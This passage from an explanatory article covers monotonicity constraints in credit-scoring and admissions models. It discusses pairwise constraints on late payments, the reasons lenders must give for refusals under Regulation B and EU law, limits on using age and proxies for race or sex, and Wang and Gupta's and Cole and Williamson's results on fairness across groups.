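The dataset's repayment codes may partly explain this drawback. According to Chen and Ye, −2 means that the customer did not use the card, −1 that they paid in full, and 0 that they carried a balance. Chen and Ye were unsure how risk should vary between these codes, but an increasing constraint requires the predicted risk to be at least as high for customers who carried a balance as for those who paid in full.

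Among customers who are behind on payments, the default rate rises until they are three months behind in September, then falls at four months. Chen and Ye suggest that lenders pass old debts to collection agencies, which press hard for payment, and that people with bad records often cannot get a card and so never enter the data. The first explanation resembles the asthma case, in which intensive care lowered the recorded death rate. A lender deciding whether to offer new credit would be unwise to treat being four months behind as better than being three months behind.

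Koklev also reversed the constraints deliberately, to measure what a wrong direction would cost. These are the resulting losses of AUC in XGBoost:

| Dataset | Expected directions | Reversed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Taiwan | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Average of all five datasets | 0.9% | 8.6% |

A lender can check its constraints with the same test. If reversing them worsens predictions much more than imposing them as chosen, the data support the chosen directions, at least taken together. In the German data, which had only 300 test borrowers, even the loss from reversing the constraints was indistinguishable from zero, so the test could not confirm the directions.

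### Comparing two kinds of late payment

Monotonicity constraints on each input separately can still leave borrowers with a reason to pay late. Credit records often count late payments in bands, such as 30–59 days, 60–89 days and 90 days or more. When a bill stays unpaid for another month, one count goes down and the next goes up. Each constraint applies only when one input changes and the others stay fixed, so together they do not prevent the borrower's score from improving.

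Pairwise monotonicity does. Suppose f predicts the risk of default, a counts the more serious event and b the less serious one. With all other inputs fixed, the condition is

f(a, b + c) ≤ f(a + c, b) for every c > 0.

*How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) distinguishes strong and weak pairwise monotonicity. The strong version requires the inequality for all values of a and b, while the weak version requires it only when a = b.

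The strong version suits late payments that differ in how late they are. An additional payment that is 90 days late should count against a borrower at least as much as an additional payment that is 30 days late, whatever else is on the borrower's record.

The weak version suits comparisons between recent and old events. For a borrower with a clean record, a late payment this year should raise the predicted risk at least as much as one from three years ago. The weak version leaves open whether five recent events are worse than two recent and three old ones, which is less clear. Chen and Ye raised this problem in 2022 with credit inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for a loan. The fifth recent inquiry may add little risk, while inquiries spread over several years may also be a bad sign.

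In an admissions example from *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023), a programme may value mathematics above verbal skill, so a student with equal scores gains more from improving in mathematics. But a student who is strong in mathematics and very weak verbally may gain more from improving the verbal score. Weak pairwise monotonicity allows this, but the strong version does not.

Chen and Ye's 2022 monotonic neural additive model gives each input its own small neural network and adds up their outputs. Training penalises violations of monotonicity and increases the weight of the penalty until no violations remain on a grid of points. A grid works much better here than in an ordinary network because each small network's curve depends on only one input. Weak pairwise monotonicity is also simple to impose, because it only requires the curve for the more serious input to be at least as steep,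 at every value, as the curve for the less serious one.

One test used about 121,000 borrowers from Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset. Without monotonicity constraints, the additive model gave more weight to payments 30–59 days late than to payments 60–89 days late. Adding the constraints corrected this, and AUC stayed at 80.0%.

However, the 2023 paper found that the weak version had not removed every reward for paying late. The constrained model added the following amounts to a borrower's risk:

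| Number of late payments | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 days late | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 60–89 days late | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 90 or more days late | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

A borrower with one late payment in each band has a total of 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If the 30-day debt stays unpaid for another month, it moves to the second band, leaving the borrower with none in the first, two in the second and one in the third, for a total of 0 + 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4. Waiting has lowered the borrower's predicted risk, because a second late payment in the middle band adds only 0.3, while emptying the first band removes 0.8.

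Chen and Ye prove that an additive model of these counts cannot solve the problem sensibly. Strong pairwise monotonicity requires the curve for serious events to be at least as steep at its flattest point as the curve for minor events is at its steepest. In practice, the effect of further late payments usually levels off. If the curve for 90-day late payments becomes completely flat anywhere, the curve for 30-day late payments must be flat everywhere, which means 30-day late payments cannot affect the model's output.

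Their solution is to feed all three counts into one network, which can let the effect of each depend on the others. They call the result a monotonic grove of neural additive models. In the new model, the borrower with one late payment of each kind has a total of 3.1, and waiting raises it to 3.2. The accuracy of the models was almost the same:

| Model | Classification error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
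| Ordinary neural network | 6.6% | 79.5% |
| Additive, unconstrained | 6.6% | 79.8% |
| Additive, weak pairwise constraints | 6.6% | 80.0% |
| Grove, strong pairwise constraints | 6.5% | 80.2% |

Only about 7% of borrowers defaulted, so the classification errors are no more informative than the accuracies in the law school experiment. The similar AUCs are better evidence that the constraints did little harm to predictive performance here.

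In the new model, a single payment 30–59 days late and a single payment 60–89 days late both add 1.7. This borrower therefore no longer gains by waiting, but also faces no visible penalty for it. A lender that wants a penalty would have to require a minimum difference between the two.

Chen and Ye found the same kind of reversal in the COMPAS data. An additive model with weak constraints gave a defendant with two past felonies a lower risk of reoffending (0.37) than one with a felony and a misdemeanour (0.50). With strong constraints, the defendant with two felonies had a slightly higher risk (0.54 compared with 0.53). *Why Groups Matter* (2024), which studies how to divide a prediction among its inputs, also uses late payments to illustrate strong constraints.

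Boosted-tree software lets users constrain the direction of each input's effect, but not how the effects of two inputs compare. A lender can still enforce the strong version of the pairwise constraint by changing how it counts late payments. The inputs become the numbers of payments at least 30, 60 and 90 days late, instead of counts for separate bands. When a debt goes from 45 to 75 days late, the 60-day count rises and the other two stay the same. An ordinary increasing constraint on each count then prevents the predicted risk from falling.

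The same change avoids Chen and Ye's negative result for additive models. Even if the curve for the 90-day count levels off, another payment 90 days late still raises the 30-day and 60-day counts, so it adds at least as much as a payment 30 days late. The model can still be a sum of three curves that a loan officer can inspect.

### Whose estimated risk changes

An applicant cannot learn from average accuracy whether a constraint will raise or lower their own score. Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) looked at individual borrowers in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, using data from Lending Club, an American platform where people lent money to one another. They trained one XGBoost model without constraints and another with monotonicity constraints, most of them based on widely accepted relationships or basic financial theory.

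The constrained model was slightly less accurate. Two of the researchers, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, describe the difference as "in the second decimal" in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*. Koklev found a smaller effect on Lending Club loans, with AUC falling by 0.1% or less in all three libraries. Koklev constrained only three of eight inputs, trained on 829,347 loans from 2007 to 2015, and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018.

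Both models relied on much the same inputs, including the length of the loan, the size of the instalments, income and FICO score. But the constraints pulled individual risk estimates towards the average. The borrowers whose estimated risk rose were often young people with higher incomes. Estimated risk fell more among borrowers who later defaulted than among those who repaid.

This last result is less serious than it sounds. Defaulters usually start with higher estimates, so any pull towards the average will tend to lower theirs more. Suppose the average risk is 20% and every estimate moves a fifth of the way towards it. An estimate of 40% becomes 36%, and one of 10% becomes 12%. The order of the borrowers stays the same, so AUC does too. The constraints can have made the ranking worse only by moving some borrowers' estimates a larger fraction of the way than others.

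Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. Whether this holds depends on where the lender sets its limit. If it rejects anyone with a risk above 38%, the borrower whose estimate fell from 40% to 36% now gets a loan, and the other borrower is unaffected. If the limit is 11%, the borrower whose estimate rose from 10% to 12% loses one. A lender that charges more for higher risk would also charge that borrower more if it still approved the loan.

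De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso warn that the changes may affect some demographic and economic groups more than others, which is a more cautious view of fairness than the one in the study's abstract. A lender can check this by comparing each group's approvals and prices under both models before it adopts the constrained one.

### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants the right to a statement of specific reasons, which lenders call an adverse action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the law, a statement that the applicant failed to reach the required score is insufficient.

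With the unconstrained two-input credit card model, a lender's reason for rejecting someone could be misleading. The lender might reject a person six months behind for being "too far behind on payments", even though catching up by three months would have made that person's score worse.

A monotone model rules this out, as Tan notes for card balances, but the applicant's score may still not improve. In Chen and Ye's monotone model of the Taiwanese data, the curve for September was almost flat once a customer was more than two months behind, so a customer who went from six months behind to three would have gained almost nothing. Chen and Ye consider this flat stretch wrong, blame misleading data, and suggest that a lender might need further constraints.

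Lenders also need a method for choosing which reasons to give. Hall (2017) demonstrates one in a programming notebook that trains a monotone XGBoost model on the credit card data and derives the reasons from Shapley values. A Shapley value measures an input's contribution to a prediction. A simple version replaces a reference borrower's value for that input with the applicant's and averages the resulting change in the prediction over different combinations of the other inputs.

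Monotonicity makes these contributions easier to interpret. If the applicant has more late payments than the reference borrower, each recorded change must raise the predicted risk or leave it the same, so the average cannot be in the applicant's favour. In an unconstrained model it can be, and the lender might then leave late payments out of the reasons it gives or have to explain why they helped.

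Hall chooses the direction of each constraint from the input's correlation with default. This is convenient, but it can give the wrong direction when inputs are related to each other, as in the earlier example where higher earners took out larger loans. An explanation based on a wrong constraint would mislead the applicant, even if it were clear.

Lenders' need for explanations affects what they compare a new model with. *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring* (Wang, Lesner and colleagues, 2020) describes work at the software company Intuit on predicting whether small businesses would repay loans. An XGBoost model with monotonicity constraints did 7% better than a traditional scorecard on the K-S statistic, which measures how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones. This suggests that a lender can gain accuracy by moving from a scorecard to constrained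 trees and still explain which way each constrained input moves the score. The comparison does not show how much the constraints reduced performance, since the scorecard was a different kind of model.

### Current rules in the United States and the European Union

American law requires lenders to give accurate reasons for adverse decisions, but it does not require monotone models. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. A notice that listed "number of late payments" as a reason could therefore comply even if fewer late payments would have lowered the score. A monotonicity constraint goes further than the notice rules because it lets the applicant safely assume that fewer late payments would not lower the score.

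Lenders that use machine learning must still follow these rules. Chen and Ye cite a 2022 statement by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. This duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it would remain even if the statement were withdrawn.

Recent changes to Regulation B concern discrimination more than explanations. The Bureau's proposal of November 2025 would remove the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results. It would also narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It left the duty to give reasons alone. (A separate provision of Regulation B limits how a scoring system may use age.)

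In the European Union, the main duty to explain is the one mentioned earlier, in data protection law. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the person must be able to understand how the system used their data, and that handing over a mathematical formula does not meet this duty. The court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

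A monotone model makes such an explanation much simpler. The lender can say that lower debt would have left the score the same or improved it, and can give the size of any improvement in this case.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive adds a right to a clear explanation and to human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's ability to repay. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026.

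The EU's AI Act also classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. That documentation could include a list of constrained inputs with a reason for each direction, although the Act does not prescribe monotonicity constraints. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties for credit scoring until 2 December 2027.

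## Limiting how a model may use a sensitive attribute

The constraints on grades and late payments apply to inputs that people can influence. A modeller can also limit how much a prediction depends on a sensitive attribute that people cannot change, such as age or race. The effect of this limit depends on how strict it is and on how much the other inputs reveal about the attribute.

### Three restrictions

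Let f(x, z) be an applicant's score, where z is the sensitive attribute and higher scores are better for the applicant. A one-sided constraint requires f(x, z′) ≥ f(x, z) whenever z′ > z. If z is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, membership can raise a person's score but never lower it. Wang and Gupta mention an American transplant policy of this kind, which gives sicker patients a higher score.

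A two-sided constraint adds the reverse inequality. The output must then be constant in z, because

f(x, z′) ≥ f(x, z) and f(x, z′) ≤ f(x, z) together give f(x, z′) = f(x, z).

A two-sided constraint makes the score depend only on the other inputs, x, so it allows the same models as leaving the attribute out. XGBoost and LightGBM accept only one direction per input, so their users have to leave the attribute out.

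Suppose an unrestricted additive model would either add 4 points for membership of the group or subtract 6, depending on the data. With the other curves held fixed, the restrictions have these effects:

| Restriction | Data favour the group | Data count against the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | −6 |
| One-sided constraint | +4 | 0 |
| Two-sided constraint | 0 | 0 |
| Attribute left out | 0 | 0 |

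When the data associate group membership with lower scores, the one-sided constraint has the same effect as leaving the attribute out. It differs only when the data associate membership with higher scores, and then people outside the group score lower than otherwise identical members. If a university has a fixed number of places, some people outside the group will lose a place as a result.

### Age in American credit scores

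American credit law contains a one-sided constraint. Regulation B lets a statistically sound credit score use age, provided that it does not give the age of an elderly applicant a "negative factor or value", according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.)

"Elderly" means 62 or older. A lender must not treat elderly applicants less favourably than its own experience warrants, or less favourably than the younger age group it favours most. The CFPB defines either practice as using a negative factor or value.

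Let s(x, a) be the creditworthiness score at age a, and e(x, a) the score that the lender's experience supports. The rule then requires, for every x and every a ≥ 62,

s(x, a) ≥ e(x, a), and s(x, a) ≥ s(x, b) for every b < 62.

The official commentary states the second condition in nearly the same words for a scorecard that awards points for age. It gives no method for comparing age groups in a model where the effect of age varies with the other inputs. Requiring the inequality to hold for every x is the cautious reading.

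This is not the same as requiring the score to increase with age. Suppose four age bands contain equal numbers of people, and the lender's data support the points in the first row:

| | Under 30 | 30–44 | 45–61 | 62 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points the data support | 0 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Smallest change that satisfies the rule | 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Best increasing fit | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

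The increasing fit also satisfies the rule, but it changes the points of people under 62, whom the rule does not protect. A 55-year-old can lawfully get 10 fewer points than a 35-year-old. A lender with an additive model can meet the rule exactly by editing the age curve after training. The lender finds the most points the curve gives to any age under 62, and raises every age from 62 up to at least that many.

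The law is looser than the inequality in one respect. A lender may use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else, even though a 65-year-old could then get a lower score than a 25-year-old with an identical record. The commentary does not count splitting applicants this way as scoring age, because elderly applicants share their scorecard with a wide range of younger ones.

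Loan officers have less freedom to use age in their judgements than statistical models do. An officer may not refuse someone for being 60, but may consider, for example, whether the applicant's income will last until the loan ends. Both officers and models may use an elderly applicant's age in the applicant's favour.

### Why race and sex are different

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* prohibits using race, sex or any other prohibited characteristic except age as a variable in a credit score. A one-sided constraint, which lets the characteristic only raise the score, does not avoid this prohibition, because Regulation B defines discrimination as treating an applicant less favourably than others. A model that adds points for women treats otherwise identical men less favourably. Adding points for the elderly also treats younger applicants less favourably, but the regulation explicitly allows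 it.

Lenders also tend to lack data on sensitive attributes. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, explain that Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex. The main exceptions are mortgages, where another law requires lenders to ask, and voluntary self-tests, which few lenders carry out. Without the attribute, a lender cannot constrain its effect and will struggle to check how the model treats each group.

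Special purpose credit programmes used to offer another route, since a lender could reserve them for a disadvantaged group. In April 2026 the CFPB adopted its November 2025 proposal unchanged. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes. American universities face a similar obstacle, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

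### Indirect use through proxies

Leaving a sensitive attribute out of a model blocks only its direct use. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan gives the example of a lending algorithm that ignores race but rejects people who attended a particular high school. If attendance there correlates closely with race, it is a proxy for race.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 borrowers. In group A 90% repay, and in group B 70% do, wherever they live. The northern district contains 80 members of A and 20 of B, and the southern district the reverse. The lender leaves out group membership and predicts repayment from the district:

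- North: (80 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.70) / 100 = 0.86
- South: (20 × 0.90 + 80 × 0.70) / 100 = 0.74

The average score is 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.836 in group A and 0.764 in group B. The model satisfies a two-sided constraint on group membership, but it still reproduces 0.072 of the 0.20 difference between the groups. It also gives a member of A in the south a lower score than a member of B in the north, although the member of A is more likely to repay.

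*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) defines proxy use as occurring when part of a model both correlates closely with the protected attribute and influences the output. The second condition matters because almost any dataset contains some input correlated with the attribute, which does no harm if the model barely uses it. In the example, only the district influences the score.

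More inputs can make the problem worse. A second input might also take one value for 80% of A and 20% of B, and be independent of the district within each group. A model that uses both inputs can guess group membership better, and the difference in average scores grows from 0.072 to 0.106. With enough such inputs, the difference would approach 0.20. Prince and Schwarcz argue in the *Iowa Law Review* that, for this reason, proxy discrimination will become a greater challenge as AI improves and datasets grow.

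Recent lending data fit that prediction. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe and left sensitive attributes out of the models. With logistic regression, a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group received favourable decisions at 0.67 times the rate of the comparison group. A neural network raised AUC from 0.734 to 0.792 but lowered the ratio to 0.58. The groups may differ in real default risk, so the ratios alone don't show how much of the disparity came from proxies.

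The age rule also doesn't limit how other variables affect older applicants' scores. Avery, Brevoort and Canner combined American credit records with demographic data and found that credit-history variables appeared to lower older people's scores and raise younger people's. A lender could give every applicant over 62 the maximum points for age, and those variables would still have the same effect.

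The same researchers found no such effect for race or sex. Kumar and colleagues caution that the finding about race depends on the Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy. Under that kind of definition, an input that predicts default equally well within each group is not a proxy, even if it gives one group much lower scores on average.

### What the law says about proxies

The final rule also removes the effects test from Regulation B. A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if the lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. The lender in the district example had no such intention, so the new text would probably allow its model.

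The change took effect on 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the Act. Kumar and colleagues wrote that federal courts had consistently upheld claims based on unequal effects since the 1980s, whereas the Bureau maintained in its proposal that no court had specifically decided whether the Act allows them. Mortgage lenders must also obey the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court has accepted such claims.

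### How leaving an attribute out changes the other effects

In the district example, the district has no effect within either group. The model learned one only because the lender had left out the input that mattered. For a linear model with one remaining input, statisticians write the learned effect as

β + γδ,

where β is the input's effect within each group, γ is the effect of group membership with the input fixed, and δ is the difference in the share of group A between the input's two values. Here β = 0, γ = 0.20 and δ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the learned effect is 0.12, which is the difference between 0.86 and 0.74.

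One remedy, perhaps surprisingly, is to include the attribute in training. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that removes proxy effects and predicts better than banning every contentious input. The modeller first fits f(x, z) with the attribute included, so that the other inputs do not absorb its effect. The score then averages over the attribute in the same way for everyone:

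g(x) = Σ_z P(z) f(x, z),

where P(z) is the share of the whole population with attribute z. In the example, everyone gets 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80, and the district no longer matters. The averaging also preserves monotonicity. If f increases with income for every z, so does g, because the weights P(z) are non-negative.

The method reduces the model's predictive power, and in this example it removes all of it, because the district predicted repayment only insofar as it indicated the group. The method also requires data on the attribute. An American lender could try it with age, but for race or sex the lender would have to train on a variable that Regulation B does not allow in a credit score.

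### Constraining the direction of a proxy

A lender that cannot train on a sensitive attribute may still be able to put a monotonicity constraint on a proxy for it. This helps when leaving out the attribute has reversed the proxy's effect in the model.

Suppose the remaining input is whether the applicant has savings. Within each group, savers repay 3 percentage points more often than non-savers. Members of A repay 20 points more often than members of B with the same savings status. If 80% of B and 20% of A have savings, the learned effect of saving is 0.03 − 0.20 × 0.6 = −0.09, so the model gives people a lower score for having savings. If the shares are reversed, the effect is 0.03 + 0.20 × 0.6 = +0.15.

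| | Savers mostly in B | Savers mostly in A |
|---|---|---|
| Effect within each group | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Learned effect with the group left out | −0.09 | +0.15 |
| After an increasing constraint | 0 | +0.15 |
| With the group in training, then averaged out | +0.03 | +0.03 |

In the first case, the constraint removes a penalty that fell mostly on group B, though it doesn't recover the true benefit of saving. In the second, it does nothing because the learned effect already has the right direction, even though that effect is five times too large and most of it comes from group membership. The constraint also can't be applied to proxies without a natural order, such as a district or a high school.

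### Cole and Williamson on resentment

Leaving out the attribute and constraining the other inputs are also the two ingredients of a fairness definition by Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*. They consider a person with permitted inputs X and sensitive attribute A, and describe two grounds for complaint:

- Class resentment: the person would have received a better score with a different attribute A′ and the same X.
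- Score resentment: someone with objectively worse inputs X′, in any group, receives a better score.

A model is monotonically fair if no possible person has either complaint. A model meets this condition if it leaves out the sensitive attribute and is monotone in every input for which some values are better than others. Inputs with no better direction, such as years in the current job, need no constraint.

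Ruling out class resentment for everyone is the same as imposing a two-sided constraint, because if two groups' scores differed for some X, people in the lower-scoring group would have a complaint. A one-sided constraint therefore creates class resentment whenever it helps anyone. In the age table above, for example, the 55-year-old with 10 points would have had 20 at age 62.

Cole and Williamson wanted to reduce differences between groups without causing either complaint. Rejected applicants had sued universities that used different cut-offs for different groups, so Cole and Williamson looked for a single rule for everyone.

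#### Why a parity penalty can punish better candidates

Their artificial example has one input, X, which could be a test score, and an outcome equal to X plus a little noise, so a higher X is always better. Both groups have the same average X, but X varies more in the majority, so most people with the highest X belong to the majority. The model must select a fixed expected number of people with the highest possible average outcome.

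| Model | Majority's odds of acceptance relative to the minority's | Better candidates ever worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 2.58 | no |
| Parity penalty | 1.13 | yes |
| Parity penalty and monotonicity constraint | 1.11 | no |

The first model accepts everyone with X above 1. The second adds a penalty for differences between the groups' average acceptance rates, which moves acceptances towards values of X where the minority is more common. As a result, everyone with X between 0.9 and 4.0 has a lower chance of being accepted than someone with X at 0.9, so a student in that range would improve their chance by answering a few questions wrongly.

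The monotone model instead reaches about the same parity by making acceptance less certain for people with the highest scores and giving people with lower scores some chance. A higher score never lowers a person's chance of acceptance. However, at a given level of parity, the people selected by the best monotone model will usually have a somewhat lower average outcome than those selected by the best unrestricted model, and never a higher one.

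#### Tests on three datasets

Cole and Williamson then trained neural networks on real data to minimise

α × |difference between the groups' average predictions| + (1 − α) × prediction error.

A larger α puts more weight on parity. The experiments compared an ordinary network, the same network with positive weights wherever monotonicity required them, and an earlier method called Fair Representations, which describes each person by their similarity to ten prototypes. Each method was trained 100 times per dataset with randomly chosen values of α. All three used the sensitive attribute during training to measure the difference between groups, but none took it as an input.

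| Dataset | People | Sensitive attribute | Outcome | Constrained inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | about 17,400 | sex | first-year grades at or above the median | GPA and LSAT score |
| COMPAS | 6,150 | race (Black or white) | reoffending within two years | four conviction counts |
| German credit | 1,000 | age, in two groups | repayment | seven, including savings, credit history and loan size |

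At the same level of parity, the monotone network was usually as accurate as the other methods or slightly less accurate. Cole and Williamson consider the loss small and probably tolerable. The German test set had only 200 people, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which would make small losses on that dataset hard to detect.

They also measured the share of test subjects who had a complaint against someone else in the test set. For the two methods without monotonicity constraints, reducing the difference between groups tended to increase this share. It was always zero for the monotone network, whose design guarantees this. A model that gave everyone the same score would also reduce the share to zero, and it would achieve perfect parity.

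The measure probably understates resentment in the other methods, especially on the German data. A complaint there requires a second person who matches on all 51 unconstrained inputs, and a group of 200 people may include no such person. Matches are easy to find on the law school data, with only two inputs.

The cause of the problem is clearest in the law school data, where women tend to have higher GPAs and lower LSAT scores than men. When α was high, the ordinary network often gave applicants a better chance of admission if their LSAT score was lower, particularly if their GPA was high. The network had no input for sex, so it used low LSAT scores as a proxy for being female to reduce the difference between men and women.

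The monotonicity constraint stops the network from rewarding a lower LSAT score, but the network can still favour women by giving the LSAT less weight than its predictive value warrants. In admissions, many people would accept that as a reasonable choice about what to value. An American lender that trained a credit model this way would find it harder to defend under the 2026 version of Regulation B. The parity term changes the weight given to neutral inputs in order to help a protected group, and a regulator could regard that as intentional use of a proxy.

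## What monotonicity does to differences between groups

A model can favour poorer applicants at every level of achievement and still give them a much lower average score. Suppose a university scores applicants from 0 to 1, with a constraint that poverty never lowers the score:

| | Low achievers' score | High achievers' score | Share who are high achievers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
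| Rich applicants | 0.2 | 0.7 | 90% | 0.65 |
| Poor applicants | 0.3 | 0.8 | 10% | 0.35 |

A poor applicant scores 0.1 more than a rich applicant with the same achievement. But 90% of rich applicants are high achievers, compared with 10% of poor applicants, so the average score is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.65 for the rich and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35 for the poor.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every subgroup reverses in the whole population. The earlier example of income and loan size was another case. Wang and Gupta cite the best-known real example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Women had a lower admission rate than men overall, largely because they applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants.

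The gap of 0.30 combines a difference in achievement with a bonus for poverty. If the university scored the rich as if they were poor, their average score would be 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75. The difference in achievement therefore puts the rich 0.40 ahead, and the bonus reduces that lead by 0.10. The constraint guarantees that the bonus is never negative, but it doesn't affect the 0.40.

### A limit on the gap

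Wang and Gupta prove a limit on how far behind the favoured group can fall. Let P_rich(x) and P_poor(x) be the shares of each group with inputs x, and let C be the largest value of P_rich(x)/P_poor(x). If scores are never negative and poverty never lowers them, then

average score of the rich ≤ C × average score of the poor.

The proof takes two steps:

Σ P_rich(x) f(x, rich) ≤ Σ P_rich(x) f(x, poor) ≤ C × Σ P_poor(x) f(x, poor).

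The first step uses the monotonicity constraint, and the second uses the definition of C, which implies that P_rich(x) is at most C × P_poor(x) for every x.

In the university example, high achievement is nine times as common among the rich, so C = 9 and the inequalities become 0.65 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 3.15. The upper limit of 3.15 has no effect because no score can exceed 1.

The limit is useful only when the two groups have similar inputs. If C were 1.2 and the poor averaged 0.5, the rich could average at most 0.6. C is at least 1, because each group's shares add up to 1, so the lemma rules out a gap entirely only if the inputs have the same distribution in both groups. The limit also weakens quickly as inputs are added. Suppose each input has a value that is 1.5 times as common among the rich, and the inputs are independent within each group. Two such inputs give C = 2.25, and ten give about 58.

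For yes-or-no decisions, Wang and Gupta derive a tighter limit that also uses the inputs of the accepted people in each group. If the scores in the example are chances of admission, the rich can have at most 2.12 times the admission rate of the poor under this limit. The true ratio is 0.65/0.35 = 1.86. However, anyone with the data to calculate this limit could calculate the two admission rates directly. A similar limit for equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among people who truly qualify, has the same drawback.

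### Making an existing model monotone

Another of Wang and Gupta's lemmas concerns a model that violates the constraint and is then corrected by projection. Here the projection is an isotonic regression across the poverty levels for each combination of the other inputs.

The projection can lower but never raise scores at the richest level, and it can raise but never lower scores at the poorest. The gap between the two levels' average scores, rich minus poor, therefore cannot grow. Wang and Gupta state the result for the average gap between neighbouring levels, but those gaps sum to the difference between the first level and the last.

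With more than two levels, the gap between another pair can grow. In Wang and Gupta's counterexample, which has four levels, the gap between the middle two rises from 0.85 to 1.2. A version with three levels works in the same way. Suppose low achievers always score 0:

| | Rich | Middle | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are high achievers | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| High achievers' score before projection | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
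| High achievers' score after projection | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average before projection | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.015 |
| Average after projection | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.045 |

The projection cuts the gap between the rich and poor groups from 0.795 to 0.36, but widens the gap between the middle and poor groups from 0.255 to 0.36. The second gap widens because high achievers gain in both the middle and poor groups, and the middle group has nine times as many of them.

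The lemma covers only this kind of correction to a finished model. Training with the constraint from the start can also change how the model uses the other inputs, so the lemma does not guarantee that the gap between the richest and poorest will shrink then.

### What equal averages can hide

Statistical parity, which requires equal averages or equal rates of favourable decisions, puts no limit on monotonicity violations. Wang and Gupta imagine a sports team that chooses between men and women whose heights have the same distribution. The team accepts every man above the median height and every woman below it. Half of each group gets in, so parity is perfect. But the violations are as large as possible in both directions, because the team accepts all of the tall men and none of the tall women, and does the reverse among short people.

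In this example C = 1, so a model that never penalised women at any height would accept at least as large a share of women as of men. But a model that satisfies parity could still penalise women at some heights. So could a model that satisfies one-sided parity, which requires only that the favoured group's average be at least as high as the other group's. For example, a national agency could fund poor schools more often than rich ones overall while favouring rich schools in some states.

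Wang and Gupta trace the problem to a 2016 result by Hardt, Price and Srebro. Fairness measures such as equal opportunity and statistical parity depend only on people's groups, their true outcomes and the decisions about them, and any such measure can miss some forms of discrimination. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) goes further and proves that no finite checklist of criteria comparing two groups can certify a model as fair, because the groups can always differ in some way that none of the criteria measures.

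Averages can also hide harm in audits of language models. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to reduce one kind of bias made other kinds worse. It found no such effect in the overall averages, but in ambiguous contexts the results were significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

### Funding for school projects

Wang and Gupta measured how monotonicity constraints affect differences between groups, using data from DonorsChoose.org, a website where teachers ask the public to fund classroom projects. The data contain 619,327 proposals. The site labeled 5.91% of them "exciting", based partly on whether the project was fully funded. The site could use a model that predicts this label to choose which projects donors see first.

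Each school has one of four poverty levels. Wang and Gupta required that the score never fall as poverty or the number of students reached increased. Without these constraints, an additive model using only those two inputs scored schools at the third poverty level lower than less poor schools at the second, in every quarter of the range of students reached.

Each violation in the table is the largest amount by which the rate of favourable decisions at a less poor level exceeded the rate at a poorer level. For equal opportunity, the rates include only proposals whose true label was "exciting".

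| Inputs | Constrained inputs | Test AUC | Parity violation | Equal-opportunity violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.517 | 0.00704 | 0.00707 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.518 | 0.00017 | 0.00037 |
| 28 | none | 0.746 | 0.00751 | 0.00397 |
| 28 | 2 | 0.746 | 0.00261 | 0.00331 |

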